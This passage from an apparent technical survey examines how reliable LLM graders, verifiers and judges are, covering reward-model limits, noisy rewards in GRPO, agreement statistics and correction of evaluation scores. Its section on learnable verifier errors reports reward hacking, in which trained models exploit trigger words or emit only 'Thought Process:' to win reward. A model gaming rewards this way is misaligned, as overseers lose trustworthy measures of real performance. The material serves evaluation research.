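√(log M) grows extremely slowly. To double it, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The law also implies that K should grow with log M. With ten times as many comparisons, K should rise by about 2.3, which in best-of-N means choosing from about ten times as many answers. The limit holds for any method of learning from the comparisons, so a larger grader cannot raise it, though a larger grader may get closer to it.

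Aouad and colleagues' experiment on noisy labels, described earlier, was part of a wider test of this law. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the value of N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts. In a second test, they reweighted the same answers by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

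With clean labels and best-of-N, the √(log M) formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest, a straight line in M explained only 57%, one in √M 80% and one in log M 99.0%. The data therefore rule out growth as fast as √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. Log M fitted the smallest proxy marginally better with noisy labels, but √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better with clean labels.

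The proof doesn't fully explain these results. In the theoretical model, a comparison carries no information about answers outside the pair, so a grader could gain nothing from answers it had never seen compared. But the test prompts were new, so practically none of the 8,192 answers to each had appeared in a comparison. The proxies must have gained by generalizing from similar answers, which the model represents only crudely through p. The theoretical limit also levels off when K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), whereas overoptimized rewards fall. The limit is for the best possible use of the data, and an actual proxy can do much worse.

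### Random verifier errors in training

Reinforcement learning uses the grader's verdicts to update the model, whereas best-of-N leaves the model unchanged. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

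Suppose two of eight answers are correct. With a perfect verifier, the average reward is 0.25, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. The verifier from the first section has a false-positive rate of 0.20 and a false-negative rate of 0.10. If its errors are random, correct answers get an average reward of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.20. The group's average is then 0.375, and the average advantages are 0.525 and −0.175, exactly 0.7 times those with the perfect verifier.

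The factor is J. An answer's expected reward is

false-positive rate + J × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0).

The first term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group's average removes it and leaves J times the true advantage. If J is positive, training still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly. At J = 0.7, the smaller advantage alone means training needs roughly 1.4 times as many steps, and the errors add somewhat more by making each step less reliable. At J = 0, training has no signal to learn from, and if J is negative, it makes correct answers less likely.

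As Gupta and Joshi note, the factor is exactly J only if the advantage is just the reward minus the group's average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which verifier errors can increase. In a large group where 1% of answers are correct, this verifier accepts about 21%. The standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.41, so the signal falls to 17% of its strength without errors, instead of 70%. If the two error rates were swapped, J would be the same but the signal would be 23%. When most answers are wrong, false positives therefore weaken the signal more than false negatives do.

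This may partly explain a result by Rad and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize. At J = 0.3, a coding model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (April 2026) tested the effect of random errors directly in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. For each problem, with probability p (the flip rate), they reversed every test result for all 16 programs written for it. This negates each advantage, so the expected signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one. The table gives the average score late in training on 90 other problems, graded by the true tests.

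| Groups reversed | J | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

Each row averages four to six training runs. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of reversing 20% of groups ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the small losses are uncertain. Even so, the model tolerated a lot of noise, which fits the idea that random errors mostly slow learning. With 50% of groups reversed, some signal remained because programs in the wrong format always lost 0.25 points.

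Noise with the same J can still lead to different scores. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards of 10% of programs individually instead of in whole groups, the best score was 0.864 rather than 0.891, and when they reversed 10% of individual test results it was 0.854, although J was 0.8 in all three cases. A likely reason is that most programs are correct late in training. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, reversing the whole group gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. Reversing only two of them teaches the model to avoid two correct programs. Each kind of individual reversal was run only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

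Some models also tolerate incorrect rewards better than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

The derivation of J assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If they also depend on something else, training can change the error rate, as in the earlier example of a verifier that accepted any answer with a certain ending. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the word was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled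 off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause a similar drop, because it gave too small an advantage over trying to solve the task.

The harm depended on how often the model initially used the trigger, multiplied by the advantage it brought. A trigger that appears in one answer in 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to the false-positive rate, so J can be almost perfect in a test before training. But the model can reuse the same trigger on every problem, while it has to find a new correct solution each time. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

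Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training raised the model's score from 0.487 to a best of 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller verifier, the model's score peaked early and then fell while the scores the verifier gave kept rising, as one would expect from overoptimization.

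The small verifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its acceptances that are right with the share of passing tests it accepts, was between 0.72 and 0.85. Yet it led to a worse result than reversing 40% of groups at random, where the best score averaged 0.817. This suggests its errors followed a pattern, though the study did not identify one. Each verifier's result comes from one training run, whereas the score of 0.900 is an average of four.

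The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size. The larger verifier was a newer release. It was also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token, so it did no more computation per token than the smaller one. Plesner and colleagues measured each verifier's accuracy on the outputs of the model it was used to train, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from differences between those outputs.

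### Agreement with reference judges

In September, Plesner and colleagues published a broader comparison, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. The verifiers graded answers to medical, financial and legal questions against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. The paper measured how well each verifier agreed with three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The same judges then graded the models trained with each verifier. The table shows some of the results on difficult medical questions, for trained models with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

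| Verifier used in training | Agreement with references (F1) | Score of 8B model | Score of 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

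Agreement with the references helps to identify bad verifiers. LFM2 had the lowest agreement, and the small model trained with it learned to write answers of about one token. Among the other verifiers, agreement only roughly predicts how well the trained models do. Both models did better when trained with Gemma 4 26B than with either of two verifiers several times its size, one of which agreed with the references more often. Qwen3 8B agreed with the references as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but the models trained with it ended up worse than they had started, and the study could not determine why.

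For the 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation between agreement and final score is 0.82 across the 11 verifiers other than Qwen3 8B. It falls to 0.65 without LFM2, and to 0.27 with all 12 included. A single failed run can therefore determine whether agreement looks like a good predictor. The study had no controlled repetitions with different random seeds, so differences of a few hundredths may be chance.

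Other measures did not fully account for the variation in final scores associated with the choice of verifier. In a statistical analysis that excluded the Qwen3 8B verifier, plain accuracy accounted for about 65% of this variation and F1 for 47%. A verifier's consistency in repeating its own verdicts accounted for almost none of it, perhaps because a verifier can repeat the same mistake.

The relationship is loose partly because agreement counts every verdict equally, whereas training depends on score differences between answers to the same prompt. If a verifier wrongly marks "recommends seeing a doctor" as met for all eight answers in a group, it makes eight errors, but each answer gains the same number of points, so the advantages stay the same. A single error on a heavily weighted criterion can do more harm if it changes which answer ranks first.

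Training settings may matter too. On financial questions, GPT-OSS 120B's grades agreed with the references more than Qwen3 Next 80B's did (0.76 against 0.66), but the model trained on them scored lower (0.38 against 0.45). By the end of the GPT-OSS run, 96% of answers were cut off at the 5,000-token limit. The low score may therefore reflect an incentive to write answers too long for the limit, rather than poor judgment of content.

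For developers, a cheap verifier can be enough. Training the 8-billion-parameter model with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier led to scores that were, averaged over all its tests, one point below those from the best verifier in each test. Gemma cost about 1% of what the reference judges would have cost. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they did not train any model with the reference judges.

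### Why a more accurate grader can teach worse

A grader's accuracy depends only on how it orders outputs, but training also depends on the gaps between its scores. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four answers, whose true rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One grader scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0, 2/3, 1/3 and 1, which ranks one of the six pairs wrongly. In the simplest form of policy training, the true reward rises at a rate proportional to the covariance between the grader's scores and the true rewards. This covariance is 0.004 for the first grader and 0.111 for the second, so the less accurate grader initially improves the model about 27 times as fast.

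Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, the variance of a grader's scores over the outputs that the model actually writes. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and most of the proof shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. The bound applies to both the true reward and the grader's reward.

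In the example, a developer could fix the problem by multiplying the first grader's scores by 33. Dividing the scores by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would also equalize the two graders, but with real graders it would also magnify small random errors in the scores. Razin and colleagues put the graders in their experiments on a common scale, so differences in variance are not just differences in units.

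Rescaling helps less when the large score gaps are between the wrong outputs. A grader might score fluent answers far above gibberish but give all fluent answers nearly the same score. Its scores would vary widely on a benchmark that includes some gibberish, but hardly at all on the outputs of a model that always writes fluently. The same grader could be good for training a weak model that still produces gibberish. Razin and colleagues prove that the best grader can differ from one initial model to another.

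They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate grader can be slower, by any factor, than training with one that ranks at most 2/n of pairs correctly, where n is the number of possible outputs. A grader that puts the best output first and all the others in reverse order ranks exactly 2/n of pairs correctly. With 100 outputs, that is only 2% of pairs, but training still moves towards the best output if the grader scores it clearly above the rest.

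This theorem assumes that the model can adjust the probability of each output separately and that training follows the exact gradient. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some of them, training on a proxy with high reward variance produced a better model than training on the true reward. But high variance helps only if the grader is right about the outputs that training favours. A grader that scores worse outputs much higher than better ones quickly moves the model in the wrong direction.

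### From benchmark scores to training results

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a grader ranks a good answer first, a task closer to best-of-N selection than to training. Malik and colleagues found that its scores tracked best-of-N results closely but were a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning. Training with a high-scoring grader could still give poor results if the grader and the model being trained came from different base models. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out graders with low scores but not sufficient for choosing among the rest.

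Test loss may better predict a grader's performance when the test resembles the intended use. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss held up equally well when used to pick the best of 1,000 answers, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. In their experiment, the validation pairs, the training pairs and the candidate answers all came from the same kind of model and prompts. A developer who picks a grader from a public leaderboard lacks this close match, and the match gets worse as training changes the model's outputs.

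## Measuring how reliable a grader is

A grader's accuracy on one test doesn't reveal why it makes mistakes, or whether it would make the same ones tomorrow. Developers therefore need to test four properties separately:

- *Repeatability* means that the grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same output again under the same settings.
- *Robustness to irrelevant changes* means that the verdict survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of two answers or rewording the instructions.
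- *Agreement with a reference* means that the verdicts match those of a chosen panel of people or a stronger model.
- *Validity* means that the verdicts measure what the developers intended to measure.

A grader can be repeatable, robust and in agreement with its reference without being valid. Suppose a grader that is meant to pick the more accurate of two answers always picks the one that cites more sources. Its verdicts stay the same from day to day, whatever the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt. It also agrees with a panel of reviewers who have no time to look the sources up, like the labellers in the first section. Yet it ranks an answer with five invented sources above a correct answer with one real source.

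Poor repeatability limits how valid a grader can appear. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that if a grader's repeated scores correlate at only 0.40, they cannot correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, with anything else, even a perfectly measured standard. Even small amounts of noise matter when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge grade 200 examples per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the full range of model scores, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

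Robustness can also mislead, since a grader that accepts everything never changes its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested seven judges with small edits, some of which changed only a text's style and some of which changed what it claimed. Judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of style scored only 0.319 for responding to changes of meaning. They tended to notice when a claim became broader, but not when it became more definite.

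### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who accept most outputs will often agree by accident. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a judge and a human reviewer each accept 80% of all outputs and give the same verdict on 85% of all outputs. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of outputs and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

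Of 200 outputs, the judge and the reviewer both accept 145 and both reject 25, and each accepts 15 that the other rejects, so they agree on 85%. If the reviewer is always right, the judge accepts 15 of the 40 bad outputs, a false-positive rate of 38% that is not visible from the agreement rate alone. J and kappa are both 0.53 here, because they are equal whenever both raters accept the same share of outputs.

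Unlike J, kappa depends on the share of outputs that are good. The verifier in the first section, with a false-positive rate of 0.20 and a false-negative rate of 0.10, has a kappa of 0.68 when 80 of 200 outputs are good but only 0.25 when 10 are. Its J is 0.70 in both cases. Kappas from datasets with different shares of good outputs are therefore hard to compare.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) compared 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people judged pairs of chatbot answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51.

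Chance agreement probably explains less than half of that gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third, and correcting 84.9% for that gives a kappa of 0.77, not 0.51. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them, so a reader has to know how a study treats ties before comparing raw agreement with kappa.

Results also depended on the benchmark. Kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge's agreement with people's preferences therefore poorly predicts whether it can detect errors.

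Norman and colleagues also found that very stable judges could have a strong position bias. This is possible because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. On MT-Bench, Qwen3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the answers swapped places. On JudgeBench it did so on 37%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and changed its verdict on 12% of pairs on MT-Bench and 22% on JudgeBench.

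The study reports position biases of 0.192 and 0.125 for these two judges, where the bias is the difference between one position's share of wins and one half. If the judges had picked a winner every time, the bias could be at most half the share of changed verdicts. The reported figures are above that limit, so ties or a different calculation must have raised them, and the shares of changed verdicts are easier to interpret.

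### Choosing a statistic

Kappa suits verdicts that fall into a few categories. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are not equally harmful, their separate error rates are more useful, and a developer can also use them to predict results on a different mix of outputs. For ordered grades, weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can be used with any number of raters and when some ratings are missing.

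Numerical scores need other measures. Suppose people give three essays 50, 60 and 70, and a grader gives them 58, 60 and 62. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, which is enough if the developer only wants to know which essay is best. But the grader is wrong by 8 points on two essays, so it would be unsuitable for awarding degrees. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the essays rather than between the raters, is 0.38. Some versions of it count a constant difference in strictness as error and others don't, so a report should name the version used.

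The choice of measure can determine whether a change to a grader looks like an improvement. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 assignments from three British universities. The models' marks were too close to the middle of the scale. Stretching Claude's marks to match the average and spread of human marks raised weighted kappa from 0.39 to 0.49 and left rank agreement unchanged. But it also raised the average error from 7.4 to 7.6 marks, because it magnified the mistakes on individual assignments.

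### Agreement with which humans?

A judge's agreement with people can depend almost entirely on which people rate the outputs. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, November 2026) used a dataset of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The scores of a 32-billion-parameter judge had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

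As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the reliability of the five crowdworkers' average was 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts, so correcting for random rating errors would barely change the result.

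The panels seem to have measured different things. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance. The news article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The experts' ratings are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to rank summarization systems, though this doesn't prove that the experts were right.

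Narayanan does not identify the cause. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second round. The study also covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. Few datasets would allow anyone to repeat it. Of the 13 that Narayanan examined, only this one has outputs from several systems and enough separate ratings by two panels to compare the panels item by item.

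"Human agreement" is therefore an incomplete description. Anyone reporting a judge's agreement with humans should state who the people were, what they were asked to do, whether they conferred and whose outputs they rated. They should also state whether the human ratings distinguish between the things the evaluation compares. Corsi and colleagues found that agreement also varied by university in real marking. The best weighted kappa between machine and human marks was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the range of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan.

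### Agreement among graders

Developers often collect verdicts from several judges and take the majority. If the judges' mistakes were independent, a majority of three judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right 89.6% of the time, as with labellers. But judges tend to be wrong about the same outputs, so the majority is usually right less often than that.

The beta-binomial vote model takes this into account. Each output has its own probability q that a vote on it is correct, and the votes are independent once q is fixed. Across outputs, q follows a beta distribution with parameters

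ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

Here p is the judges' average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two votes. If ρ is close to 0, q is about the same for every output. If ρ is close to 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judges are almost all right or almost all wrong together. Averaging over q gives the accuracy of the majority. With three votes, its gain over a single vote is

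p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ).

At p = 0.8, the gain is 9.6 percentage points when ρ is 0, 1.6 when ρ is 0.5, 0.7 when ρ is 0.66 and almost zero when ρ is 0.97. These figures assume the beta distribution. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, points out that pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often a majority of three is right, because that also depends on how often all three are right together.

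In July 2026, Yang and colleagues tested a beta-binomial model on repeated verdicts from the same judge. On LLMBar, error correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 points on this dataset, compared with 0.8 for the beta-binomial model.

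Judges from different companies make less similar mistakes, but still far from independent ones. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that nine leading judges carry about two effective votes. The figure comes from Kohli (May 2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine judges from seven model families classify whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority label of 100 people. With n judges, the number of effective votes is

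n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the real ones. The mean correlation was 0.391, giving 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of examples, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 examples, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more similar.

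People disagreed about many of these examples, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority answers. But Kohli found only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 examples where at least 80% of people gave the same label. Choosing one judge from each family didn't help, because the best judges in different families made similar mistakes.

The number of effective votes also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, studied 32 judges on the same kinds of task. The panel had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes for deciding whether an answer was right, but it estimated how people's labels divide between the categories as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. In small panels, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones could make the votes more diverse and the majority more accurate,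 because the most accurate judges duplicated each other's votes.

A panel can be useful even if it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, a panel of 21 judge configurations had about 2.6 effective votes, yet it beat every individual judge. But among the small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

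Agreement among graders is weak evidence of accuracy because graders can share the same errors. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, each of the three models repeated its own marks almost exactly, and the models' marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.91. But all three marked weak work too generously and strong work too harshly. At Manchester, the models agreed with each other most and with human markers least.

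### When combining weak verifiers helps

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It combined 33 reward models and judges to choose the best of many answers to each question. Giving them different weights, instead of averaging their scores equally, raised the share of questions with a correct final choice by up to 11.2 percentage points.

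Most of the difference comes from how much the verifiers differed in accuracy. Their success rates varied by up to 37.5 points, whereas the error rates of Kohli's judges were all between 28% and 36%. Suppose three verifiers make independent errors and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best verifier alone. The optimal weights are proportional to the logarithm of each verifier's odds of being right, here 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best verifier always outvotes the other two and accuracy is 90%. The 11-point gain comes entirely from ignoring the two weaker verifiers. When all the verifiers are equally accurate, their weights are equal and weighting gains nothing. On Kohli's main dataset, weighting judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%.

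The comparisons also use different baselines. An ensemble can easily beat a plain average that includes poor verifiers and still be no better than the best single verifier, which Kohli compared against.

The 11.2-point gain relied on correct labels for all the answers. Weaver, the method that the paper proposes, needs labels for only about 1% of the data. It discards the worst verifiers, then estimates the accuracy of the others from how often pairs of them agree. If two verifiers err independently, the chance that both accept an answer is

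(share of good answers × t₁t₂) + (share of bad answers × f₁f₂),

where t and f are the rates at which each accepts good and bad answers. With enough pairs, Weaver can solve for the unknown rates. Shared mistakes violate the independence assumption and can make two verifiers that copy each other look accurate. *CARE* (2026) addresses this by estimating hidden influences that judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and reports better results than majority voting or averaging.

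### Reliability of a single verdict

A panel of judges with 80% accuracy may be almost certain about some outputs and guessing about others. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a particular majority verdict is wrong, without using correct labels. They model each judge's log-odds of preferring one answer as the sum of the panel's underlying preference on that pair, the judge's own leaning, and the effect of changes such as swapping the order of the answers. They count a verdict as risky if the panel is divided, if judges' stated probabilities don't match what the other judges' answers predict, or if irrelevant changes would shift the result.

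On Chatbot Arena, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of all pairs, but on only 19.5% of the pairs in the half that the method rated safest. When the best of four simpler methods chose the safest half, the error rate was 22.2%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, the error rate fell from 23% to 6.2%. A developer could accept the safest verdicts and have people judge the rest. However, the model estimates the panel's consensus rather than the truth, so it can still rate a verdict as safe when every judge confidently makes the same mistake under all conditions.

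### Where the variation comes from

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variation in scores among its sources. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates it with simulated scores for 120 pieces of writing. Three models score each piece with four versions of the same instructions, five times each. Real differences between the pieces have a variance of 1.089. The other components that can change their order are

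- 0.052 for pieces that do better under some instructions than others,
- 0.154 for pieces that some models rate higher than others do,
- 0.072 for effects specific to one combination of model and instructions, and
- 0.108 for variation between runs.

The generalizability coefficient is the real variance divided by itself plus the error variance. For one score it is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. Averaging divides each error component by the number of conditions it covers, which shows where extra calls are worth most:

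| Instructions × models × runs | Calls per piece | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

Agreement between repeated runs was 0.93, because a fixed model with fixed instructions repeats the same quirks every time. The values here are invented, so they illustrate the method and don't predict how real judges behave. The simulated models also gave longer texts higher scores than human raters did, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. Every model had this bias, so the analysis counted it as a real difference between the texts, and neither the coefficient nor the agreement statistics showed it. Kishore detected it only by checking whether length predicted the difference between machine and human scores.

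A study can only estimate the variation that its design includes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives the example of KR-20, a statistic that measures how consistently the items of a test vary together. With one judge and one prompt, its value depends largely on the responses being graded. In one case it was 0.52, the same value that a scorer that made no errors would have had.

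### A worked reliability report

Suppose a travel company wants a judge to decide whether a new chatbot's answers are better than the old one's. All figures below are invented. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals, a standard confidence interval for proportions, except for J, whose interval is a normal approximation.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Output source | 422 customer questions, each with one answer from the new chatbot's final version and one from the old |
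| Reference panel | Three timetable specialists, working separately with the timetable open; majority verdict; average kappa between them 0.70 |
| Exclusions | 22 ties according to the panel; no unreadable verdicts |
| False-positive rate | 40 of 160 pairs where the old answer was better: 25% (19–32%) |
| False-negative rate | 36 of 240 pairs where the new answer was better: 15% (11–20%) |
| Agreement | 81% raw, kappa 0.60; J 0.60 (0.52–0.68) |
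| Order swaps | Verdict changed on 48 of 400 pairs: 12% (9–16%) |
| Repeats | Five identical verdicts on 376 of 400 pairs: 94% (91–96%) |
| Relevant edits | Verdict changed on 31 of 50 pairs after a correct time in the winning answer became wrong: 62% (48–74%) |
| Error correlation | 0.46 with a judge from another family, which was wrong on 80 pairs; both were wrong on 44 |

The company randomized the answer order when measuring the error rates. It made the five repeated calls with fixed settings and did not reuse stored responses.

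Asking this judge the same question more often would help little, since its verdicts rarely change when a question is repeated. Order effects account for about 6 of its 19 points of error, which is half the share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped. The company could grade each pair in both orders and send pairs with conflicting verdicts to a specialist. Most of the other errors must have another cause. One possibility is that the judge misses wrong times, as it often did in the edited answers.

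Adding the second judge would help somewhat. The two judges agree on 332 pairs and are wrong on 44 of them, or 13%, which is better than 19% but too high for the company to treat agreement as proof. Independent judges with these error rates would both be wrong on about 15 pairs.

These results apply to one version of the chatbot. If the company trains the chatbot against the judge, it should measure both error rates on the chatbot's own outputs at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend. A check on 100 pairs would take less work, but with 40 pairs where the old answer was better, a false-positive rate of 25% would be uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, so the check would detect only a large change.

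## Correcting an evaluation for grader error

Suppose system A answers 60% of questions correctly and system B answers 55%. A grader accepts 90% of correct answers from either system, but accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's. A scores 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58%, and B scores 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 63%. The weaker system appears to lead by 5 points, and grading more answers would only make this wrong result look more certain.

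A judge can reverse an entire ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no questions when the judge marks answers against its own and every system is right wherever the judge is right. A system then loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, system C on 85 and system D on 95. C matches the judge on the 80 questions the judge gets right and the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. D matches the judge on the same 80 but only 5 that both get wrong, so it scores 85.

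A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still rank two systems in the wrong order. If it agrees with people on 90% of each system's outputs, it can overrate or underrate either system by up to 10 points. Without further assumptions, its ranking is therefore reliable only if the systems' true scores differ by more than 20 points.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a developer knows the grader's error rates, the true rate follows from the observed one. The grader accepts good outputs at a rate of one minus the false-negative rate, and bad outputs at the false-positive rate, so

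observed rate = false-positive rate + J × true rate.

Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For A, J is 0.80 and the corrected rate is (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80 = 60%. For B, J is 0.60 and the corrected rate is (0.63 − 0.30)/0.60 = 55%, so the correction restores the right order, with A above B.

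Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the observed rate. The standard error grows as 1/J, so the variance grows as 1/J². It is 4 times as large at J = 0.5 as with a perfect grader, and 25 times as large at J = 0.2. In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates too. Suppose they have grader verdicts on N outputs, and both human labels and grader verdicts on another n. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for large samples as

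(1/J²) × [p(1 − p)/N + (θg(1 − g) + (1 − θ)f(1 − f))/n],

where p is the observed rate, θ the true rate, f the false-positive rate and g the false-negative rate. The part divided by n stays the same however many outputs the grader scores.

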